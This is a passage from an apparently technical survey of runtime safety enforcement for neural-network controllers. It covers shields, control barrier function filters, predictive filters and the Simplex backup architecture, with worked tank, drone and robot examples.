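
The game assumes that anything the model permits may happen. If every action has some small chance of causing an accident, the safe set is empty and no shield of this kind exists. Jansen and colleagues therefore introduced probabilistic shields, which calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation and block the action if that probability is above a threshold.

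Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, use a threshold that depends on the available alternatives. The shield permits action $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot p(a) \le p_{\min}$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the controller takes $a$ and then makes the safest possible choices. $p_{\min}$ is the lowest such probability among the available actions. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$, it permits only the safest. If some action carries no risk within those steps, the shield blocks every action that does.

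A fixed limit on crash risk, such as 1 per cent, could leave the controller with no permitted action. The relative rule always permits the safest available action, even if that action has a 40 per cent chance of a crash.

Small risks also add up over many decisions. A probabilistic shield still has the final say over the network, but it only limits the estimated risk of each decision, so the original constraint is no longer hard.

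Probabilistic shields can still be useful where certainty is not possible. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), reports that one team wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari games and enforced them with shields that had a limited look-ahead. The survey describes the resulting players as the safest then available.

### When there are too many states

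The lookup table grows exponentially with the number of quantities it has to cover. One tank measured in whole litres from 0 to 100 has 101 possible levels. Ten connected tanks have more than $10^{20}$ combinations of levels, before counting the valves, and no computer can store an answer for each.

One remedy is to divide the work among several shields. For systems with several learning controllers, the survey describes a method that builds either one shield for all of them or several shields that each check a smaller group. When a joint action is unsafe, the shield changes the actions of as few controllers as possible.

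Another remedy is to compute only the part of the table that the plant will need soon. A service robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. During the drive, an online shield calculates which situations could arise at the next junction and how risky each turn would be. If another robot commits to a route in the meantime, the shield can update the risks, reusing much of its earlier work.

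Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which each player steers a growing snake and loses after a collision. The shield always finished in less than a second when looking up to 17 steps ahead. At 20 steps it took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and near 30 the average exceeded ten seconds. Longer snakes greatly increase the number of possible positions but made little difference to the computation time. An earlier offline shield for a similar, though not identical, game took about six hours to compute and looked only ten steps ahead.

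With a look-ahead of 15 steps, the shielded player won about 96 per cent of its games after training, compared with 54 per cent for an unshielded one. It lost no games to collisions during training. This test of a probabilistic shield does not prove that collisions are impossible.

According to the survey, online shielding has no guaranteed upper limit on its computing time. A robot at a junction can usually wait for the shield's answer, but a tank keeps filling, so its controller needs a fallback command in case the answer is late.

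A shield also needs the current state of the plant, but sensors may supply only part of it. If the level reading is accurate to within one litre and shows 94, the true level could be 95, so the shield must forbid opening. In general, it can allow an action only if the action is safe in every state that fits the readings. After a few steps, there may be no such action. To rule this out in advance, the software has to play the game over sets of possible states, and $n$ states form up to $2^n$ sets. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with experiments, instead assume that the state is fully observable to a known precision. For other cases they suggest particle filters, which track many weighted guesses about the state but produce an estimate rather than a guaranteed range.

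The model can also be learned from data. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues suggest learning how other robots behave in a small area and applying the result to a larger one. They also describe adaptive shielding, which keeps re-estimating probabilities during operation and periodically computes a new shield. Both methods reduce the work of writing a model by hand, but any error in the learned model carries over to the shield.

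### Clocks, and when to hand control back

The tank's rules give time in steps, but some equipment has rules in continuous time, such as "once the light is on, keep it on for between one and five seconds". Bloem, Jensen and colleagues build timed shields for these rules, using automata that can check and reset clocks.

A timed post-posed shield has to handle missing commands as well as bad ones. If a light must be switched off within five seconds and the controller has not yet done so, the shield cannot tell whether the command is about to arrive. It waits until any further delay would break the rule, then switches the light off itself.

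Returning control is harder than taking it because the shield can't observe the controller's internal clocks and state, which may no longer match the shield's own after a fault. The shield therefore runs several fault models side by side. One might represent a controller that reset a clock at the wrong moment, and another a controller that jumped to the wrong state. As new commands arrive, the shield discards the models that don't fit them. It stops intervening when all the remaining models match its own state. For some systems, engineers can also compute a shield that guarantees recovery within a fixed time.

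This guarantee takes a lot of computation, because covering every fault of a given type can require exponentially many fault models. Sometimes recovery is impossible. For example, if the fault changes a clock that the controller never resets, the resulting mismatch is permanent. The proof also assumes a single, temporary fault. That is plausible for a glitch in conventional software, but a neural network that responds badly to a particular input will probably do so again the next time it receives it. A basic timed shield doesn't need this assumption, because it keeps correcting without guaranteeing that it will hand back control.

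### Enforcing goals as well as limits

A shield that only prevents accidents would allow the tank's controller to leave the heater off forever. "The water never exceeds 90 °C" is a safety rule, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. "Whenever the water is cold, the heater eventually comes on" is a liveness rule, meaning that something good keeps happening. Liveness rules are difficult to enforce because no finite delay violates them; the heater could still come on later.

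*Follow the STARs* describes shields that enforce both kinds of rule on an already trained network. Software first analyses the map of possible moves between states and produces a template that sorts some of the actions into three kinds. The controller must never take unsafe actions, may take others only a finite number of times, and must keep choosing from certain groups of actions as long as it keeps getting the opportunity.

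At run time the shield adjusts the probability $\mu(a)$ that the network gives to each action $a$:

$$\mu'(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ must eventually stop} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, n_G & \text{if } a \text{ is in a group } G \text{ that must recur} \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the controller has already taken $a$ in that state, and $n_G$ is the number of opportunities it has missed since it last took an action from $G$. The shield rescales the results to add up to 1, removes any action whose share is at or below a small threshold $\theta$, rescales again, and picks an action at random according to the new probabilities.

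Suppose that whenever the water is cold, the network gives 0.1 to heating and 0.9 to waiting, and that $\theta$ is 0.1. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the probability of heating rises to 55 per cent after ten missed opportunities and 100 per cent after 80. If $\gamma$ is 1, heating is certain after eight. An operator can change $\gamma$ while the plant is running, for example to send a robot to its charger urgently when the battery is low.

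If the network gives an unsafe action a probability of exactly 1, removing that action leaves no probability to rescale. Adding a tiny probability to every action first prevents this.

Computing the template requires a complete map of the possible moves, but not their probabilities. The computation time grows as a power of the number of states, and the exponent rises with the complexity of the goal. If an operator adds a goal later, the software can usually combine templates rather than start again. If an actuator fails, the software can mark the missing actions as unavailable. The shield can enforce a liveness rule only from states in which the goal is still achievable.

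The main test used 383 randomly generated grids, between 5 and 13 cells on a side. A robot had learned to collect as much reward as possible, and the shield also had to make it keep returning to a target region. Over 100,000 steps per grid, the shielded robot returned much more often than one whose moves were just made more random, while earning a similar reward. Raising $\gamma$ increased the number of returns but reduced the reward, especially when the target was far from where the robot earned reward. A second test used a simulated lunar lander that could touch down safely but not always on the pad. Its results are recordings, with no measured success rate. Both tests are simulations, and the grids are far smaller than most plants.

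For many plants, a rule with a deadline is more useful than one that only requires something to happen eventually. The rule "the heater comes on within ten minutes of the water getting cold" can fail at a definite moment, so it is a safety rule, and an ordinary or timed shield can enforce it.

### What being overruled teaches a network

If a network is still learning, a replacement raises the question of which action should get the credit. Suppose the network proposes opening the inlet at 98 litres, the shield keeps it closed, and the tank earns a reward of 5 for that step. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording what happened:

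| Method | What the network learns from |
|---|---|
| Naive | Opening earned 5 |
| Penalty | Opening earned 5 minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Keeping the inlet closed earned 5 |
| Both | Opening earned 5 minus a penalty, and keeping it closed earned 5 |

The naive method records something false about the valve, but its record is accurate for the plant and shield combined, where proposing to open the valve at 98 litres leads to a reward of 5. Recording the safe action describes the plant correctly, but the network did not choose that action. Off-policy learning algorithms can still learn from it, because they can use actions the network did not choose. The safe-action method is less suitable for on-policy algorithms, which are designed to learn from the network's current behaviour.

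The naive method can make a network dependent on its shield. Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe proposals may become part of the best policy, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but is not guaranteed to eliminate them, so under either method the shield has to stay on after training.

A network's dependence on the shield doesn't weaken the safety proof, but it matters when one of the proof's conditions fails. If the network keeps outputting commands that would fill the tank past the limit, safety depends on the shield's model being exactly right, whereas a network that has learned to stay well below the limit leaves some margin for a faulty sensor or a pump stronger than the model assumes. Engineers should therefore measure how often the shield intervenes, even if no intervention has ever failed.

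The type of correction also affects which actions the network tries. Projection moves each unsafe choice to the nearest safe one. If the heater may run at up to 40 per cent power and the network proposes every setting from 0 to 100 per cent equally often, projection runs the heater at exactly 40 per cent in about 60 per cent of the trials. Replacing unsafe choices with a fixed safe action makes the network try that action disproportionately often, whereas replacing them with random safe actions spreads the trials out. Masking does not change how the network explores, because the network chooses only among safe actions.

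Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection using five learning algorithms on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that moves in two dimensions. All three kinds of correction kept the system safe throughout. Replacement, one of the simplest to build, gave the best average performance, and penalising the network for each intervention improved performance further.

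The ranking is a useful starting point, but two small tasks are too few to show that it holds for plants in general. Masking may also have been at a disadvantage, because no method existed for masking continuous actions and Krasowski and colleagues devised a simple one. Their method stretches or shrinks the network's whole range of actions to fit a safe range with the same midpoint. It would not work for a heater limited to between 0 and 40 per cent, because the midpoint of that range is 20 and the midpoint of the heater's full range is 50. Masking has no such restriction when the actions are a short list, as with the inlet valve.

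The finding on penalties also conflicts with an earlier one. In the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the only shielded learner to find the best path submitted a ranked list of three actions and received no penalties. Learners with penalties ended up with a worse path. Whether a penalty helps probably depends on how close the best policy comes to the limit.

Evidence also differs on whether to use the shield during training at all. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues trained controllers for a line of simulated cars that had to follow a leader as closely as possible without coming within five metres of each other. They tested each controller in 1,000 runs. (The paper also gives the number as 10,000, but the average length of the runs fits only 1,000.) With a shield, no cars crashed. The other results were:

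| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a shield only after training | Reward with a shield throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

The controllers that trained without a shield and received one afterwards did better in all five cases than those that had a shield from the start. In the four-car case, preventing 13 crashes in 1,000 runs reduced the reward by more than a third. The leader's acceleration was random, so it rarely went from full speed to a complete stop. The unshielded controller could therefore increase its reward by following closely, while the shield always has to allow for a full stop.

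Bloem and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to investigate the advantage of unshielded training, and their controllers varied a good deal in quality. A difference in rewards could plausibly explain the conflict with the grid-world results. The survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues reports that enforcing safety can improve learning when safe behaviour also improves performance. In the grid worlds, crashing reduced the robot's reward, whereas in the line of cars, the reward encouraged the controllers to approach the distance at which the shield had to intervene.

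A team with a good simulator can train one controller with a shield and one without, keep the better one, and make sure it has a shield before it runs any equipment. A network that learns on the plant itself needs a shield from its first action, because the actions it proposes early in training are largely random.

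## Correcting continuous control signals

The inlet valve is either open or closed, so a shield can list which settings are safe. The heater can run at any power from 0 to 12 kilowatts, and the water can be at any temperature, so no finite table covers every case exactly. A safety filter instead uses an equation describing the plant to calculate which commands are acceptable at each moment. If the network's proposal is acceptable, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the acceptable command closest to the proposal.

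### How much power the heater may use

Suppose the tank holds about 12 litres, far less than in the earlier heating example, and loses heat quickly. Its temperature $T$ changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 0.02u - 0.001(T - 20)$$

degrees Celsius per second, where $u$ is the heater's power in kilowatts. The first term is the heat from the heater, and the second is the heat lost to a room at 20 °C.

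Engineers first choose a barrier function $h$, which is zero or more while the plant is within its limit and negative once it is outside. For the 90 °C limit they can use $h = 90 - T$, the number of degrees left. The filter could allow full power until $h$ reached zero and then prevent any further rise, but a late or slightly wrong reading would cause an overshoot. The control barrier function condition slows the approach instead:

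$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The gain $\alpha$ is 0.01 per second here, so the margin may shrink by at most 1 per cent of its current size each second. With ten degrees left, the temperature may rise by at most 0.1 degrees a second, and with one degree left, by 0.01. As long as the condition holds, $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$. If the water starts below 90 °C, the right-hand side approaches zero but never reaches it, so the water stays below 90 °C.

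Since $h = 90 - T$, the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises. Substituting the heating equation gives

$$0.02u \le 0.001(T - 20) + 0.01(90 - T)$$

which simplifies to $u \le 44 - 0.45T$. At 80 °C, a proposal of 12 kW would heat the water by 0.18 degrees a second, so the filter cuts it to 8 kW. At 90 °C the most it allows is 3.5 kW, which only replaces the heat being lost. Below about 71 °C it allows full power. A gain of 0.1 would allow full power up to about 88 °C, but would leave much less room for error.

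The calculation uses the thermometer's reading rather than the true temperature. If the thermometer reads 2 °C low, water at 91.8 °C reads as 89.8 °C, and the filter allows 3.59 kW, which is exactly the heat lost at 91.8 °C. The plant can therefore settle at that temperature even though every check passes. Engineers who know that the reading may be up to 2 °C low can set the limit in the barrier function to 88.2 °C, so that the water settles at no higher than 90 °C.

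### The quadratic program

Most plants have several actuators and several limits. Suppose the plant's state $s$ changes according to

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f_0(s) + g(s)\,u$$

where $u$ is now a list of commands, $f_0$ describes how the plant moves by itself and $g$ describes the effect of the commands. For the heater, $f_0$ is $-0.001(T-20)$ and $g$ is 0.02. The filter then solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - N(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(s)^\top \big(f_0(s) + g(s)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha h(s)$$

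$N(x)$ is the network's proposal, $U$ is the set of commands the actuators can carry out, and $u^*$ is the command the filter sends. $\nabla h(s)$ gives the rate at which $h$ changes with each state variable, so the left-hand side of the constraint is $dh/dt$. Each additional limit adds a constraint of the same form. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the filter in this form, also with a constant gain.

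This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in $u$. Solvers handle such problems quickly and reliably. With one heater and one limit, the solution is the smaller of the proposal and the permitted maximum.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that a replacement command can be close to the original and still serve the robot's goal badly. The smallest correction that keeps a drone from hitting a pillar may be a slight turn to the left, even if the shorter route is on the right.

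A valid barrier function can also be hard to find. Some industrial filters start from a known safe set and intervene only at its edge. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn such a set into a barrier function by measuring how far the set would have to shrink or grow for its edge to pass through the current state. One parameter determines how early the filter intervenes. They also train a faster approximation, but their formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

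### When no command satisfies the constraints

The heater's quadratic program always has a solution below 90 °C, because switching the heater off satisfies the condition. Other plants are harder to constrain. For example, a car's brakes change its speed directly but its distance from a wall only indirectly, so if $h$ is the distance $d$, the brake command doesn't appear in $dh/dt$.

The usual remedy is to apply the condition twice. The first requires the speed $v$ to be at most $\alpha d$, and the second limits the acceleration so that the speed stays within that limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall, is exactly at the limit and must brake at 10 metres per second squared. If its tyres can manage only 8, the program has no solution, even though the car could still stop in 25 metres.

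A better barrier function subtracts the stopping distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 8}$$

Full braking then always satisfies the condition, provided the road has the assumed grip. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how engineers can check in advance, over a whole region of states, whether the safety limits are compatible with the actuator limits.

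The program should include the actuator limits, because clipping its answer afterwards may produce a command that no longer satisfies the barrier condition. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) reports simulations of a machine with limits on its position and pitch. Two conventional controllers with clipped commands failed in all 16 stress tests, the first after about 1.2 seconds. A filter that allowed for the actuator limits and disturbances kept the machine safe in all of them. The conventional controllers had no safety filter, so this comparison measures the benefit of the whole filter rather than the harm done by clipping.

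Constraints can also conflict. A drone may be able to avoid a wall or an approaching person, but not both. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) tests this unusually directly, because its software converts written rules about robots and people into barrier functions. Conflicts between constraints accounted for 98 per cent of the programs without a solution. Four of the test scenarios had 466 violations in total, each within a second after a conflict. Most of these conflicts arose when people moved towards a drone or a robot with a hazardous load, and in over half the violations the robot was not moving towards the other party.

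With a learned policy in control, every episode contained a violation when the filter was off, and 11 to 65 per cent still did when it was on, depending on the scenario. The filter took at most 6.1 milliseconds per step, so lack of computing time did not cause the remaining violations. No command can keep a slow robot away from a person who is determined to walk into it. A system used where this can happen needs either a weaker rule or a fallback for when no correction exists.

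### Disturbances and gaps between checks

The heater's equation leaves out anything the engineers didn't know about. If an unmodelled source adds $d$ degrees a second while the heater runs at the maximum the filter allows, the temperature changes at $0.01(90 - T) + d$ and settles at $90 + d/0.01$. Half a kilowatt of extra heat, or 0.01 degrees a second, therefore takes the water to 91 °C.

Subtracting the largest expected disturbance from the right-hand side of the constraint restores the guarantee and reduces the maximum power at 90 °C from 3.5 to 3 kW. When there is no disturbance, the water then gets no hotter than 89 °C, so the plant loses one degree of its range. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to plants that differ from their models in this way. If engineers learn the model from data, the calculation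 must also include the model's error. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors with a fixed bound from errors described by probabilities, which support only a probabilistic guarantee.

The derivation also assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously. A digital controller checks at intervals and holds its command in between. At 80 °C the filter allows 8 kW, but if the heater stays at 8 kW, the water passes 90 °C after 105 seconds. A controller that checked every two minutes would overshoot even though every command passed the check. *Physical AI* warns that guarantees proved in continuous time may not hold for sampled or delayed commands. One check a second is more than enough for the tank, because one second is far shorter than $1/\alpha$, which is 100 seconds.

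Fast machines leave less room. Many drone filters treat the drone as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded, whereas a real drone must first tilt. Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026), in *FastBridge*, show that

$$\dot h_{\text{real}} = \dot h_{\text{predicted}} + \nabla_v h^\top e_a$$

where $e_a$ is the difference between the real and the commanded acceleration and $\nabla_v h$ measures how strongly the barrier depends on velocity. If the last term is negative enough, the drone breaks a condition that the filter has just confirmed. In their simulations the error was small below 1 metre per second and grew rapidly with speed. The simple filter still avoided every obstacle, but with almost no clearance. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) similarly reports minimum clearances of 0 to 1 millimetre in simulation,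 which is a success on paper but leaves no allowance for a real sensor.

### Safe but stuck

Suppose a robot's goal is directly behind a round pillar and its network always proposes driving straight towards the goal. As the robot approaches, the filter removes more and more of the forward motion. The proposed motion has no sideways component, so the robot stops in front of the pillar and stays there.

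*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses this effect mathematically. Without obstacles, the original controller would reach the target from any starting point. Adding a filter can create new resting points, endless loops, and paths that lead further and further away. Each of these outcomes satisfies the filter's constraints, which do not require the system to reach the target.

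*Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a flight test in which a real drone received a constant command to fly forward at 1 metre per second down a cluttered hallway. The filter steered it round some obstacles and over another until it reached a dead end, where it hovered. The drone met all the original constraints throughout, although the combined barrier value dipped slightly below zero at times because of model errors and changing observations. Getting out would have required a different route, and a filter that minimises the change to the current command does not search for one.

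### Looking further ahead

Engineers also use three other methods to keep continuous commands within limits:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | A model, a known safe end state, and time to optimise a sequence of commands | The limits hold from any state with a valid first plan |
| Reachability analysis | A model with bounds on disturbances, and often heavy computation | The limits hold for every disturbance within the bounds |
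| Constraint layer in the network | Constraints it can calculate from trusted measurements | If exact, every output satisfies the written constraint; if learned, nothing is certain |

A predictive safety filter plans $n$ steps ahead and solves

$$\min_{u_0, \ldots, u_{n-1}} \lVert u_0 - N(x) \rVert^2$$

subject to the plant model, the limits at every step, and a last state from which a simple controller can keep the plant safe for ever. For a car, the last state might be a standstill. The filter sends only the first command and then plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it carries on with the old one, which still leads to the safe end state. With an accurate model, this means the filter never runs out of safe commands once it has a first plan. It also removes the need for a barrier function, but the optimisation is larger and, for many plants, harder to solve.

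A network can do most of this planning. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a network proposes a whole sequence of commands and a filter tests it. In simulation, 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of episodes broke a constraint without the filter and none did with it, though the simulated plant matched the model. For a robot arm, the network and filter together took 0.25 to 0.69 milliseconds, depending on the planning horizon, while full optimisation took 5.7 to 39 milliseconds.

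The filter at first required each new plan to meet a fixed standard for reducing a measure of cost. Under this rule, it applied only 4.4 per cent of the network's plans for the arm and 35.7 per cent for a vehicle. A more flexible tolerance raised these figures to 97.1 and 98.3 per cent without weakening the convergence proof.

Reachability analysis calculates which states a plant could reach. Software works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which no command can prevent a violation. This is the continuous counterpart of the game that produces a shield, and it also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. The result can serve as a barrier function, and *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) develops this connection.

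Forward reachability analysis can calculate, as a vehicle drives, all the positions that it and its neighbours might occupy over the next few seconds. *SanDRA* (2025) uses this to check a language model's driving decisions before the car acts on them. It combines the analysis with traffic rules written in temporal logic to find driving corridors in which the car can obey the rules. If the model suggests a lane change and no corridor exists for it, the system can discard the suggestion. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the approach to robots. In both cases the guarantee depends on assumed limits on what others may do, so it does not cover a driver who brakes harder than assumed.

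### Constraints inside the network

A constraint layer performs the correction as the last stage of the network. For the heater, the layer would output the smaller of the proposed power and $44 - 0.45T$. If $T$ comes straight from the thermometer and training can't alter the formula, the layer is a symbolic checker inside the network and gives the same guarantee as a separate filter. The advantage is that training can adjust the rest of the network to account for the correction.

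*VLSA* (2025) places a quadratic program after a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. A filter like this still needs the obstacles' locations. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides its filter with signals from the vision-language-action model's own attention mechanism, the part that weighs which inputs matter. This avoids running a second network, but the model then influences the information used to check its output.

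Other designs train a network to imitate the correction. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to estimate how much harm each action could lead to, and another to change unsafe actions as little as possible. When no action looks safe, the second network aims for the least harm. A simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints learned to fall away from a person after a hard push. In a walking test, the robot stayed safe 99.95 per cent of the time and kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without a filter. Zhang and colleagues say that the learned estimate is not a formal certificate.

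Removing the filter after training is riskier still. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trained simulated drones to absorb a filter's corrections and then switched the filter off. Groups of three, the size used in training, had no collisions. In groups of 16, the collision rate was 7.0 per cent with the standard settings and ranged from 1.3 to 36.0 per cent depending on how much weight training gave to imitating the filter. An exact filter would have applied its constraints in the larger groups too.

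### Generating a plan that meets the constraints

Some networks propose a complete movement instead of one command at a time. A flow-matching model gradually turns random noise into a plan, such as a sequence of positions and motor commands. A designer could correct the finished plan, but the nearest valid plan may look nothing like the movements in the training data. Correcting after every step also has a drawback, because it restricts early versions that are still mostly noise and will never be executed.

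Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, a method from MIT, impose the constraints only on the predicted final plan. (WebWire's *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations* dates the journal version to September 2026.) Let $t$ run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished plan. At each step, the model estimates the finished plan, $\bar z$. HardFlow then solves

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; J(z) + \frac{\lambda t^2}{2\,\Delta t}\lVert z - \bar z \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(z) \le 0$$

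where $J$ is a cost such as the length of the path, $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from the model's estimate, $\Delta t$ is the step size and $c(z) \le 0$ stands for all the constraints. The next version of the plan is $t\hat z + (1-t)w$, where $w$ is an estimate of the noise. At the last step $t = 1$, so the noise term vanishes and the output is $\hat z$ itself. If any valid plan exists and the solver finds one, the output therefore satisfies the constraints.

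In 50 simulated trials, a robot arm had to reach a target past obstacles that were missing from its training data. The unmodified model avoided collisions in 6 per cent of trials, the best competing method in 76 per cent and HardFlow in all of them. HardFlow took 0.19 seconds to produce a plan, against 0.06 for the unmodified model. In a maze, HardFlow again had no violations but took 4.1 seconds instead of 0.08. That is fast enough for planning a route in advance but far too slow for correcting a drone's motors.

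In the same table of results, one competing method avoided collisions in only 46 per cent of the arm trials, even though it corrected the plan after every step, including the last, and its finished plans should therefore have satisfied the constraints. Either the solver sometimes failed or the arm departed from its plan. HardFlow could fail in the same ways, because it relies on the same solver and on a model of the arm fitted to the same data. Its 50 trials without a collision are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 6 per cent.

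### Tests on real robots

Corsi and colleagues tested a wheeled robot that follows spoken-style instructions, such as which area to drive to. A large model interprets the instruction and the camera image, and a small network chooses the movement using distances from a laser scanner. The robot picks from a short list of actions, so the checker is a shield rather than a continuous filter. With the shield on, there were no safety violations in three simulated settings, including this one. The shield changed few actions and reduced performance slightly. They then moved the indoor system to a real robot without retraining.

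Before the robot runs, software looks for ranges of inputs in which the small network always chooses a safe action. The shield then checks only the actions chosen for inputs outside those ranges, which can save computing time. The software certifies the ranges only probabilistically, so a small share of the inputs in them could still produce an unsafe action that the shield wouldn't check.

Drone flights provide better evidence on speed. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a filter ran 250 times a second on the drone's own computer, so each cycle had to finish within four milliseconds. In three flights past nine cylindrical obstacles, the filter pushed the drone sideways when necessary and otherwise let it follow a straight line.

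Tscholl and colleagues flew a drone four times through a scene that software had reconstructed from images as 87,356 small ellipsoids. The filter treated each ellipsoid as an obstacle. It ran 20 times a second on a laptop on the ground, took 34 milliseconds on average and met its 50-millisecond deadline in 99.8 per cent of cycles. The drone hit nothing and never came closer than 16.7 centimetres to an obstacle. The team made no unfiltered flight for comparison, so it is unknown how many collisions the filter prevented or how much it delayed the drone. In simulation, a drone using a related version of the filter flew paths 15 per cent longer than one using a competing filter and took 10 per cent more time to arrive.

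Both of these drone tests took the drone's position from an external motion-capture system, which is far more accurate than the sensors most drones carry. Even so, the drone's behaviour differed from the model, because commands took about 80 milliseconds to arrive and the motors didn't respond exactly as predicted. The quadratic program had no solution in one of 4,092 cycles. In 2.8 per cent of cycles, the drone was outside the region where the filter could certify its emergency manoeuvre, which was to brake and hover. It was still clear of every obstacle at those moments because the researchers had added a margin around each ellipsoid.

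## Switching to a verified backup controller

A drone that brakes and hovers when its safety filter can't find an acceptable command has switched to a second, much simpler controller. Some designs use this switch as their main protection. They leave the network in charge until the plant gets too close to a limit, then give full control to a backup controller, rather than correcting individual commands.

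### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have often tried to make critical software more reliable by building several different versions of it. In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) looked for a better use of that effort. Foo, in slides with the same title, summarizes the argument that dividing the work among versions can raise or lower reliability, and that having one simple, reliable component to secure the critical functions matters more. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, describes the resulting system as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

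Sha's design, the Simplex architecture, has three components:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. Here it is the neural network.
- The backup controller does the job less well, or only brings the plant to a safe condition. Engineers have proved that it keeps the plant within its limits if it takes over in time.
- The decision module reads the plant's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller's commands reach the actuators.

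The switch is in time if it happens while the system is still in the recoverable region $R$, the set of states from which this particular backup keeps every constraint satisfied for ever. $R$ is usually smaller than the safe set, which also includes states that only a more capable controller could recover from. For example, a car heading for a fallen tree might still be able to swerve round it, but if the backup only brakes, the car may already be outside $R$.

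Because the decision module checks only at intervals, it can't wait until the plant reaches the edge of the region. It leaves the network in control only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{\Delta}(s) \subseteq R$$

where $s$ is the current state, $\Delta$ is the time between checks and $\mathrm{Reach}_{\Delta}(s)$ contains every state the plant could enter before the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

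Suppose the fictional tank now has a narrower inlet and a slower valve. The level rises by 0.5 litres a second while the inlet is open, and the valve takes 8 seconds to close. The engineers assume full inflow during those 8 seconds, so closing the valve adds 4 litres, and the backup can prevent an overflow from any level up to 96 litres. Checks run every second, and the level can rise another 0.5 litres before the next one, so the threshold is 95.5 litres. If the decision module left the network in control at 95.6, the level could be 96.1 at the next check and 100.1 by the time the valve closed. If the level reading is one second old, the threshold drops to 95, and if the sensor may also read a litre low, it drops to 94.

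This threshold assumes that the network will issue the worst possible command. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) also describes a less restrictive test, which simulates how the plant would respond over one step to the command the network has actually proposed. With this test, the network could stay in control at 98 litres if the inlet was already closed and the command kept it closed. If the plant's response is uncertain, software has to compute all the states that the command could lead to.

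A larger recoverable region lets the network stay in control for longer. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) combines advance calculations with reachability analysis during operation. For a pendulum balanced by a motor of limited strength, the usable region was 227 per cent larger than with an earlier method.

The region is only as accurate as the plant model it is based on. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds a monitor of the model's uncertainty, which can also trigger the switch. Its backup controller tolerates some physical failures as well as software ones.

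### Handing control back

In the original design, an advanced controller that failed stayed off until a person re-enabled it. That makes sense after a software crash, but a network that makes an error about one obstacle may still be the best controller for the rest of the journey.

If the backup controller returns control to the neural network as soon as the switching condition allows, the two can alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. For example, if the network keeps filling the tank while people draw water, the level hovers around 95.5 litres and the valve wears out. Setting a separate, lower threshold for returning control, say 90 litres, prevents most of this switching.

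Phan and colleagues used two distance thresholds to switch control of a simulated rover that drives between obstacles. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next step would leave less than 41 centimetres to the nearest obstacle. That distance is made up of 20 centimetres for braking, 20 for clearance and one for gaps between the rover's sensors. The network gets control back at 81 centimetres, which rules out another switch for the next four steps. For a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, software instead simulates the network and the patient ten steps ahead and returns control only if the network would not trigger another switch in that time.

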